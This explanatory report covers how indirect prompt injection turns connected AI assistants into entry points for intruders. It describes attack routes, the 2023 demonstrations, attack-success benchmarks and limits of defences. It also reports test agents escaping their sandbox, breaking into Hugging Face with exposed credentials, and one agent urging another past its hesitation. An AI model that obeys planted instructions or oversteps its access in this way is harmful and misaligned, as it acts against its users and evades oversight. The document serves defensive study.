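# How language models connected to other systems can let intruders in: unauthorised calls and compromise that lasts

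## How a connected model can become a way into other systems

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot send a message, move money or delete a file. Developers add such abilities with ordinary software that reads the model's output and carries out the actions specified there. A *connected model* is a language model whose output can trigger actions in other software, and it is an *agent* when it takes several steps on its own. Assistants that search a mailbox, coding tools that run commands and browsers with a built-in chatbot are all connected models.

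Connecting a model to other systems creates a security problem that the model alone does not have. Much of the text that reaches a connected assistant comes from people with no right to direct it, such as email senders, website owners and anyone who can edit a shared document. These people can write instructions into that text, and the model may act on them using access that its user granted for another purpose. Security researchers call this technique *indirect prompt injection*. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The damage may be a single action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, or the planted text may end up in the assistant's saved notes and influence it again weeks later.

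### The tool-call loop

The *harness* is the software around the model. It assembles what the model reads, carries out the model's actions, and holds the passwords and keys those actions require. The model's *context window* is everything it reads at one moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation, retrieved documents, the results of earlier actions and any saved memories. A *tool call* is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments.

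Suppose an employee has connected an AI assistant to her work accounts. It can read her mail and the files that colleagues share with her, send mail in her name, edit her calendar, and keep memories from one conversation to the next. This kind of assistant is ordinary. Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent* teaches beginners with a tool that creates calendar events. The employee asks the assistant to find the message in which a supplier proposed a meeting and add the meeting to her calendar.

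1. The harness assembles the context. It puts together the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, the saved memories and the employee's request, and sends all of this to the model.
2. The model emits a tool call, in this case a mail search with the supplier's name as its argument. So far nothing has happened in the mailbox.
3. The harness reads the call, attaches the credential that it stores for the mail service, and sends the request. The mail service checks the credential and returns the matching messages.
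4. The harness adds those messages to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model. The supplier's words now stand in the same window as the employee's.
5. The model emits another call, this time to create a calendar entry, or it writes its answer. The harness keeps going round until the output contains no further call or the run hits a limit.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." This is reassuring in one respect, because the harness is ordinary code and its developer can make it refuse a call. But it also means that the model can cause the employee's mail to be read or sent without holding her credentials, and an attacker who can influence the model's output does not need them either.

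An intruder can get in when a tool's results return to the model. Whoever wrote the supplier's message has written part of the input from which the model produces its next call. In Anthropic's format, the results return in a message with the user's role, although a separate label marks them as tool results. The developer can't always check the results before the model reads them. For some tools, such as web search and web fetching, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may do several searches before the developer's application receives any response.

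### Connectors, access tokens and memory

A *connector* is software that links the harness to one outside service. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and passed to a fund under the Linux Foundation a year later. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

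MCP splits the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, and it acts as the harness. Model Context Protocol describes clients as "connectors within the host application". Servers supply data and tools, such as the mail search. Under the architecture rules of Model Context Protocol (2026), each client communicates with exactly one server and keeps it separate from the others, while the host gathers context from all its clients. A message from the mail server and the tools of the calendar server can therefore end up in the same context window, where the separation between connections no longer applies.

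The standard also leaves a good deal of control with the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. The specification recommends that a human be able to deny a call, but it uses "should" for this and "must" for other duties, such as validating inputs and controlling access on the server. An office assistant can therefore comply with MCP without ever asking the employee before it sends mail.

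The harness usually gets into the employee's mailbox with a *delegated access token*. When she connects the account, the mail provider asks for her approval and issues the token, a string of characters that lets a program act for her without knowing her password. The harness stores the token and attaches it to every request. *Scopes* limit what the token permits, so a provider can let a program read mail but not send it. In the November 2025 rules of Model Context Protocol (2025), the client makes its requests "on behalf of a resource owner", here the employee.

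Under the same rules, clients should request only the scopes they need. But if a server does not indicate which scopes an operation requires, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported, because a general-purpose client rarely has enough information about a particular service to choose among them. The list is supposed to be minimal, and whoever wrote the server is responsible for keeping it so. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol, and a connector that runs locally on the user's machine takes its credentials from the environment there.

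The mail service can use a token to check which account a request acts for and which operations it may perform, but not who originated the request. According to the security notes in Model Context Protocol (2026), requests with a stolen token "appear legitimate to resource servers". An attacker who steers the model can make requests that look just as legitimate without stealing a token, because the harness attaches the genuine one to the call. The result is an *unauthorised call*, a tool call that the receiving system accepts even though nobody entitled to request it has done so. Long before language models, computer scientists called the general pattern the *confused deputy*, meaning a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers induces to use them.

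The last component is *persistent memory*, a store that the assistant writes to in one session and reads in later ones. It lets the office assistant note that the employee prefers meetings before noon and apply that next month, even though each new conversation otherwise starts from a fresh context. Anthropic lists memory, along with running shell commands and editing files, among the tools whose format it publishes but which the developer's application executes. Writing to memory is therefore a tool call, so text that can induce the model to send an email can induce it to save a note in the same way.

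### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the older form, a user types instructions that conflict with the developer's, hoping to redirect the model or make it reveal instructions the developer meant to keep hidden. These users were mostly attacking the chatbot they were using. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what happens when the hostile text comes from someone other than the user, and named this indirect prompt injection.

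*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the situation with three terms. $G_u$ is the user's task, $X_e$ is the external content the agent consults while working on it, and $M_a \subset X_e$ is the part of that content an attacker controls. For the office assistant, $G_u$ is the request to schedule the meeting, $X_e$ is the set of messages the mail search returns, and $M_a$ might be one message among twenty. The attacker may not know what the employee asked for, although a guess helps because the search has to return his message. The message enters the context as material for the task, but it then affects the agent as though its sender were entitled to set tasks. The paper calls this an "authority mismatch".

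That paper counts an indirect injection as having arisen only when the planted instruction gains influence over the agent's behaviour. Greshake and colleagues also use the word for the planted text itself. If a mailbox holds fifty planted messages and the model ignored them all, it contains fifty injections in the broader sense and none in the narrower one. The broader sense is more useful for security work. It treats placing the instructions as the injection, and whether the model follows them as a separate question.

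### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Using a threat classification from computer security, they sorted the possible consequences into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. "Intrusion" covers cases where the model becomes an entry point into the victim's systems. These include calls to other programming interfaces, planted text that survives the session because the model copies it into memory, malicious code suggestions, and a model that fetches new instructions from the attacker's server. They expected more kinds to follow once automated systems ran with little oversight.

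An attacker can leave the planted text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or trick a user into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues also described concealing the text by putting it in an image, encoding it, or planting only a short text that makes the model fetch a longer one.

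Most of the researchers' evidence on intrusion comes from a mock application, a chat program they built on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. Its tools could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send mail, read an address book, and store notes. This makes it much like the office assistant, but without the calendar and shared files. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the program could not reach any real website or account. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero so that others could reproduce the runs.

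The team also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and whose internal workings they could not see. A version in the sidebar of the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own machines, so that the public would not come across them. Bing Chat followed the instructions, even with prompts of a kind that its filters normally stopped when a user typed them into the chat. In most cases it kept following them for the rest of the conversation. This is better evidence than the mock application provides, because Microsoft had built and protected the product independently of the experiment. However, the sidebar chatbot had limited reach. It answered questions and searched the web, but had no mailbox to send from.

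To demonstrate *remote control*, the researchers returned to the mock application with GPT-4 and started with a model already compromised by planted text. They had it contact a simulated attacker's server and retrieve new instructions. It did so, then answered the user in a pirate accent, as those instructions required. If the model repeated this at every request, an attacker would have a lasting channel for changing its instructions without planting anything further. The demonstration covers only this channel and takes the initial compromise as given.

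The *persistence* demonstration imitated long-term memory with a key-value store, a simple database that files each note under a label. In one session, the model read planted text that led it to save part of that text in the store. The researchers then reset the model, and it behaved normally. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it read the saved text and the pirate accent returned without a second injection. The relapse depended on the user's request, which makes it milder than what later attacks aimed at. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a worse kind of persistence, in which long-term memory influences every later interaction without anyone looking anything up.

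In another run in the mock application, which again used simulated mailboxes, an incoming message caused the assistant to read the address book and send the planted text to the contacts there, where other assistants might read it in turn. A stranger could have sent that message, and it led the model to use its tools against its user's interest. This partly answers the objection that talking like a pirate is harmless, and that a model which agrees to do it might still refuse to forward confidential mail.

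The experiment on *code completion* produced much weaker results. GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types, ran on OpenAI's Codex model and drew its context partly from files the programmer had recently opened. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in a comment inside a software package. While the package was open in the editor, those instructions could enter the context and alter the suggestions, until the completion engine dropped them to make room. This worked in small examples, but the team found it "very sensitive to context", and the effect shrank considerably when they embedded the text in larger applications. They could not say whether the attack was feasible in practice, because the rules by which Copilot assembled its context were proprietary. The attack also depends on the programmer accepting the suggestion. The team acknowledged that anyone who can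 get a programmer to import a malicious package can already run code on the programmer's machine, but planted comments have the advantage that automated tests do not detect them.

Greshake and colleagues did not measure a success rate. They argued that rates are hard to define in open-ended conversations with users, and left the matter to others. They did report that the planted texts were rather simple to write and often worked on the first attempt, with spelling mistakes uncorrected. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the closest products to an office assistant on the market. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that the route exists and took little skill to use at the time, but poor evidence of how often it would have worked against a deployed assistant, and even weaker evidence about the models that have replaced GPT-4.

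### Which cases count as an intrusion

Only some of what Greshake and colleagues demonstrated amounts to breaking into anything. Some of it misleads a reader, which is bad enough but is a different kind of harm with different remedies. An intrusion through a connected model requires all of the following:

- an outsider influences what the model reads;
- the model can exercise powers that the outsider lacks;
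- the effect lands in another system.

An "outsider" is anyone who lacks authority to use a system, even if they work for the same organisation. A colleague who can edit a shared file but has no access to the employee's mailbox is an outsider to that mailbox. Strictly, the powers belong to the harness, which holds the credentials, but the model's output triggers their use. "Another system" means anything outside the conversation, such as a mail server, a calendar or a code repository. The assistant's own memory store also counts, because it sits outside the model and changes only when a tool call writes to it.

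Measured this way, the demonstrations sort themselves rather differently than under the headings of 2023.

| Demonstration by Greshake and colleagues | Tested on | Where the effect landed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message that spreads to contacts in the address book | Mock application | Other people's mailboxes (simulated) |
| Planted text saved to memory | Mock application | The memory store, then later answers |
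| New instructions fetched from the attacker's server | Mock application | A web request, then the answer |
| Short planted text that triggers a search for a longer one | Mock application | A search request, then the answer |
| Planted comment that alters code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | The programmer's code, if accepted |
| Coaxing a user into revealing a real name, to pass on through a link or search query | Mock application and Bing Chat | The attacker's records, with the user's unwitting help |
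| Fake prize offers and links to malicious pages, in one case from encoded instructions | Bing Chat | The user, who has to click |
| False summaries, politically slanted answers, undisclosed advertising, suppression of a newspaper, denial of Einstein's Nobel Prize | Bing Chat | The answer that the user reads |
| Endless background tasks, silenced replies, corrupted searches | Bing Chat | The chatbot's own service |

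The spreading message meets the definition of an intrusion most fully, though Greshake and colleagues classified it as malware. The demonstrations of remote control and memory are closer to components of an intrusion. They show how an attacker could keep control of the model, but the only visible result was a change in how it spoke. Most of the effects on Bing Chat reached a person but no other system. The theft of a name is a borderline case, because information does reach a system the attacker controls, but mainly because the user was persuaded to reveal it.

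The definition also separates intrusion from some neighbouring problems that news reports tend to run together with it.

A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to get output that the model's developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for something dangerous. The user writes the hostile text and receives the result, and ordinarily no other system changes. Prompt injection can use the same techniques, and Greshake and colleagues used jailbreaking methods inside planted text to obtain false summaries. The distinction between a jailbreak and an intrusion is less clear when a customer talks a shop's support assistant into issuing a refund he is not owed. He is the user and types the text himself, so this is direct prompt injection. It is also an intrusion, because he is an outsider to the shop's payment system and has used the assistant's power to issue refunds, which he lacks, to move money.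 Most intrusions use indirect injection because most assistants act with their own user's access, but the definition does not require it.

A *backdoor trained into the weights* is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model, for example by tampering with its training data, and that a particular input triggers. Greshake and colleagues noted that their own attack, prompt injection, resembles this but requires far less technical skill and money and almost no control over the model. Prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged, so the model behaves normally once the planted text is gone from its context and memory, whereas a backdoor remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. Greshake and colleagues also call a connected model a "backdoor" into the systems around it, but they are referring to its position among those systems, not to a change in its weights.

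*Criminals who use a model as a hacking tool* pose a different threat. A fraudster might have a chatbot draft phishing mail, or an intruder might have an agent search a company's servers for weaknesses. The model they direct gives them skill and speed but no access to the victim's accounts, which they must still gain by exploiting a weakness or deceiving someone. The victim need not use a language model at all. In an intrusion through the office assistant, the attacker uses the victim's own assistant, which already has access to the victim's accounts.

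The hardest contrast is with *agents that break into systems with no attacker behind them*. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test required them to retrieve an answer by exploiting software. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents stuck on tasks they could not solve had looked for solutions on other companies' servers. They collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the technical post-mortem and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did affect another system, but no outsider had planted text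 to make them do so, and they gained access as they went rather than starting with legitimate access to Hugging Face for anyone to exploit.

The distinction is not that clear-cut. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this coordination. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along on the board. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems lay outside its task, and paused; another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same weakness, in which an agent takes its goals from text that nobody in authority wrote. The July 2026 incident falls outside the definition because other agents wrote the text. It would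 have met the definition if an outsider had found a way to post on the board and used it to direct agents whose access he did not have.

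## Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Developers can tell a connected model to ignore instructions that it finds in other people's mail, and most of the time this works. The argument that it will never work well enough to protect a mailbox by itself has four premises:

1. Everything the model works from reaches it as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text.
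2. Training, and nothing firmer than training, determines which parts of that sequence the model follows as instructions.
3. An attacker can search for text on which this trained behaviour fails.
4. The harness executes the tool calls that the model emits.

If all four hold, an outsider with enough patience can get a call executed in any system that relies on the model's judgement alone. The model therefore cannot be the only *security boundary*, meaning the only point at which a system stops outsiders from causing unauthorised actions. This conclusion applies even to a model that resists 99.9% of prompt injection attacks.

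### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software turns the whole context into a list of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$. The model then computes

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n),$$

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the list and repeats the step until an answer or a tool call is complete. For the office assistant, the first 800 tokens might be the developer's instructions, the next 30 the employee's request and the next 300 a supplier's message. All of them enter the formula in the same way. Special markers show where each part begins, and the harness can stop an outsider from forging them, but the markers are tokens too. They shift the probabilities without shutting anything out.

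In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. He argued that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because, inside a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'".

His premise doesn't quite prove that much. A program that predicts tokens could in principle have learned to disregard every instruction in a tool result. David C mostly writes that full mitigation may never come, though in one place he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated". The evidence supports the weaker claim. The model receives instructions and data as a single token sequence, so it has no built-in barrier between them, but this doesn't establish how good a barrier training can supply.

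A designer might also change the architecture so that every token carried a second value, set only by the harness, that marked it as instruction or data. This would be a real improvement, because outsiders could not alter the value and the model would no longer have to infer from a distant marker which part of the text it was in. But training would still determine how the network responded to the value. To guarantee the separation, the designer would have to cut every path from the data to the choice of action, and then the assistant could not do its job, because the date in the supplier's message has to reach the calendar.

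Marking untrusted text applies the same idea but takes less effort. The harness wraps the supplier's message in tags or changes the appearance of the whole text, and the developer's instructions explain that anything marked this way is only data. David C cites work by Microsoft in which such marking made injection harder, and notes that even simple tags can help. He also describes marking as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. The model still has to read the tagged text to summarise it, and whatever it reads can affect what it does next.

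### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have met a similar problem before. SQL is the language in which most business software queries its databases. Suppose a company has a staff directory with a search box, and the program behind it pastes whatever the user types between two quotation marks:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Okafor'
```

This works until someone looks for O'Neill:

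```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Neill'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and parses the remaining letters as part of the command. Here the user only gets an error message, but an attacker who carefully chose the characters after the apostrophe could make the database run his own command, which is called SQL injection. David C points out that an attacker may be able to extract or modify the entire database through one innocent field on a web page.

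The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program leaves a gap in the command and sends the surname separately:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
```

The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the value, and then only compares the value with the surnames on file. A search for O'Neill works. If someone types an entire SQL command into the search box, the database looks for an employee with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The program doesn't need a list of suspicious words or a guess about the user's intentions, and the protection works for every possible input.

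The industry was slow to adopt the remedy for SQL injection. According to David C, researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that prompt injection will repeat this history without an equivalent remedy.

A prompt can imitate a parameterised query in English, such as "Summarise this message for the employee: ?", and the harness can deliver the message under a separate label, as Anthropic's format does with tool results. But no component fixes the task first and then treats the message as an inert value. A database can compare surnames letter by letter without using their meaning. An assistant has to work with the meaning of a message, and sometimes that meaning *should* change its actions. If the supplier writes that Thursday would suit him better, the assistant should schedule the meeting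 for Thursday, but the same sentence in a newsletter should change nothing. The two cases differ only in how the sentence relates to what the employee wanted, which the model has to infer. The employee might also ask the assistant to deal with whatever the finance team's latest message requests, in which case the data does contain the instructions.

Developers can recover part of the SQL guarantee when a task needs very little from the text. If ordinary code accepts only a date from the model, a hostile message can make the model return a wrong date but cannot make it send an email. This protection comes from code outside the model, and it gives up most of what makes a language model useful.

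David C therefore recommends dropping the analogy with code injection and thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who it is acting for. He thinks that with a language model they can only reduce how often the confusion occurs and how much damage it does.

### How far training can go

Laboratories train their models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything that arrives through a tool. Nothing enforces this ranking, but that would hardly matter if the training were good enough. Recent results make this objection much stronger than it was in 2023.

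OpenAI's main method is adversarial training. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its models, so that it could train the models to resist them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of this attacker's direct injections and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The failure rate on indirect attacks thus fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

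OpenAI also tested both models in a simulated browsing task where they could find a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of samples. Astra read and used the board in some runs but never followed the instructions, even though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke that behaviour.

These results suggest that language models can tell instructions from data to some extent, but not that the separation is enforced. An engineer can examine how a database handles a parameterised query and establish that no surname will ever run as a command. Nobody can yet examine a model's weights and establish that it will never treat the text of an email as a command, so developers test the model on a sample of attacks and report how many it withstood. OpenAI's sample came from the same line of automated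 attackers that it used in training, which probably makes the result look better than it should. Astra did less well on attacks written by people outside the company.

### What attackers find when they look

Attackers try variations of their text until one works, and then they use that one. A failure rate of one in 480, which would be excellent if failures came up at random, is therefore weaker protection against them.

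Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on the largest public measurement of what such searching achieves, a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by attacking 13 models whose names were hidden. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as shop or hospital software, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a screen by mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the agent was working on an ordinary task, and the participant could write the text in one part of the material it was about to read, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file.

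An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check urgent mail, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Successes came at a nearly steady pace, so the participants weren't running out of ideas by the end. Dziemian and colleagues also found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. However, participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, so the results may overstate how readily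 attacks transfer on their own.

The participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker who writes to an employee out of the blue has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur. But some of the rules made the participants' task harder. They had only one turn, so they couldn't build on the agent's reply, and an attack that did the damage but left a trace in the answer usually counted as a failure. Real attackers can also make up for some of what they don't know by subscribing to the same assistant, filling a mailbox of their own and practising the attack on it.

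Defenders could instead try to filter hostile text before the model reads it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. More elaborate defences have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Dziemian and colleagues, summarising work by Nasr and colleagues (October 2025), write that adaptive attacks easily get past defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks.

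### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which laboratories now use to compare models. Testers replay stored attacks and estimate the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published its own results with GPT-6 Astra, using 1,810 attacks from the 2026 competitions.

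| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
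| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Anthropic and OpenAI obtained different figures for it, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Opus 5 still looks harder to attack than Astra, because its rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's comparison, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Cheaper models may be less resistant. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests but was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its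 remaining weakness on that benchmark was in work with graphical interfaces.

All these numbers depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Just 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the open competition, but 4.7% of single attacks succeeded in a Gray Swan test that used only "very strong" ones, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rankings can even reverse. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, but worse in Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark.

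Results depend just as much on the kind of work the agent does and on the safeguards a company adds around the model. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, while a single attempt on an agent with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. For browser agents, VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In an earlier browser test, described in Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the rates for the older Opus 4.5 were 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The later rate without safeguards is probably higher because the test was harder, not because Anthropic's models got worse, since that rate fell from one generation to the next within the later test.

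In the most impressive single result, no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios with added safeguards in place, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in 129 is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. That limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face, but they are not a random sample of what future attackers will write.

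None of these tests settles how well the same models withstand attempts to write to their memory, which needs separate experiments.

### Repeated exposure

An assistant that handles mail all year gets many chances to fail. If each hostile item succeeds with probability $p$ and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success among $n$ items is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each item has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 items has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, that at least one succeeds. The chance reaches 50% at 693 items.

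This calculation counts only hostile items, so an employee who receives 1,000 messages, ten of which carry an attack, faces a risk of about 1%. An attacker who sends one hostile message to each of 1,000 people, and does not care whose account he gets into, has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Sending the messages costs him almost nothing.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and published measurements don't support it. The last column below applies the formula to the measured rate for one attempt.

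| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
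| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In every row the attackers did worse than the formula predicts, probably because success rates differ widely between situations. Suppose half of all situations are completely safe and attacks succeed 0.2% of the time in the other half. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts in one situation is only about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help in the safe half. For any given average, the more the rate varies between situations, the lower the chance of at least one success.

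In the extreme case, an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 assistants that run the same model with the same settings. The outcomes may then be almost perfectly correlated, so that either nearly all the assistants resist or nearly all give way. The expected number of break-ins is still one, as it would be if the outcomes were independent, but the attacker has a 0.1% chance of nearly 1,000 break-ins instead of a 63% chance of one or a few. This changes little for a company with a single mailbox, but it is a much worse kind of risk for the provider whose model runs all 1,000 assistants.

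Attackers who learn from their failures push the odds the other way, because their hundredth attempt is better than their first and others can copy an attack that works. Defenders can learn from failed attacks too. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their text, and he advises companies to log failed tool calls to spot early attempts. The 63% is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small probabilities add up. A real figure would require knowing how attempts relate to one another, which nobody has measured for deployed assistants.

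### What follows for the harness

The remaining premise, that the harness executes what the model emits, is the easiest to deny, because developers can have the harness refuse certain calls or hold them for approval. The premise is false for those calls, and the attack may fail. But the protection then comes from something other than the model, which is the approach the argument supports.

Relying on the employee to notice an attack afterwards is a weak substitute. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment in their competition because users tend to look only at an agent's final answer. Most products record tool calls, but the records are long and complicated, and few people will read them after asking for a summary of their mail.

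Companies give clerks access to payment systems although a convincing forged email can deceive a clerk, but sensible companies don't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. They cap what one person can pay out and require a second signature above a certain sum. Defenders of connected models sometimes point out that people fall for tricks too. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that a model's judgement shouldn't be the only protection either. A model may resist some tricks better than a tired clerk does, but an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model beforehand, and a text that deceives one copy will probably work on thousands of others. A clerk may also grow suspicious at the tenth strange request, while an assistant usually meets each one in a fresh context.

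Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but David C's advice to designers doesn't depend on the exact rate. He advises them to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input can use every tool the model can call, and to work out the worst the attacker could do with those tools. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

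## Unauthorised calls made with legitimate credentials

When a request reaches a mail server or a payment system, the operator can have the system check three things:

- who is calling (authentication);
- whether that caller may do this (authorisation);
- whether somebody entitled to the action wanted it (intent).

Nearly all services check who is making a request and whether they have permission, but assume that the user intended it. This is reasonable with an ordinary mail program, which sends a message when its user presses a button. The assumption is unsafe with a connected language model, because text written by someone else can cause the model to make a request the user didn't intend.

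### What the mail service can check

Suppose the supplier's message contains planted text that leads the office assistant to send the company's price list to a stranger. The model emits the call, and the harness attaches the employee's token. The mail service first confirms that the token is genuine, unexpired and belongs to the employee's account. It then confirms that the token's scopes include sending mail, which she granted so that the assistant could answer her correspondence. Both results are correct, so the service sends the price list.

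The log now has an entry for this message and another for a reply that the employee did ask for.

| Logged detail | Reply to the supplier | Price list to the stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | The employee's | The employee's |
| Program | The assistant | The assistant |
| Network address | The harness's server | The harness's server |
| Token | Valid | Valid |
| Operation | Send mail (permitted) | Send mail (permitted) |
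| Recipient | The supplier | An unfamiliar address |

Only the recipient hints at anything wrong, and people write to unfamiliar addresses every working day.

The mail service can't check who wanted the message sent, because the request contains only a token, an operation and its arguments. The conversation that would show this stays with the harness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a longer example, in which a user asks only for a summary of invoices and planted text in the inbox triggers a payment. The payment service can authenticate its caller, but it can't tell that a stranger's text caused the call. Sending the whole conversation with the call would help an investigator afterwards, but before accepting the call the service would still have to work out whose words caused it, a judgement the model has already got wrong.

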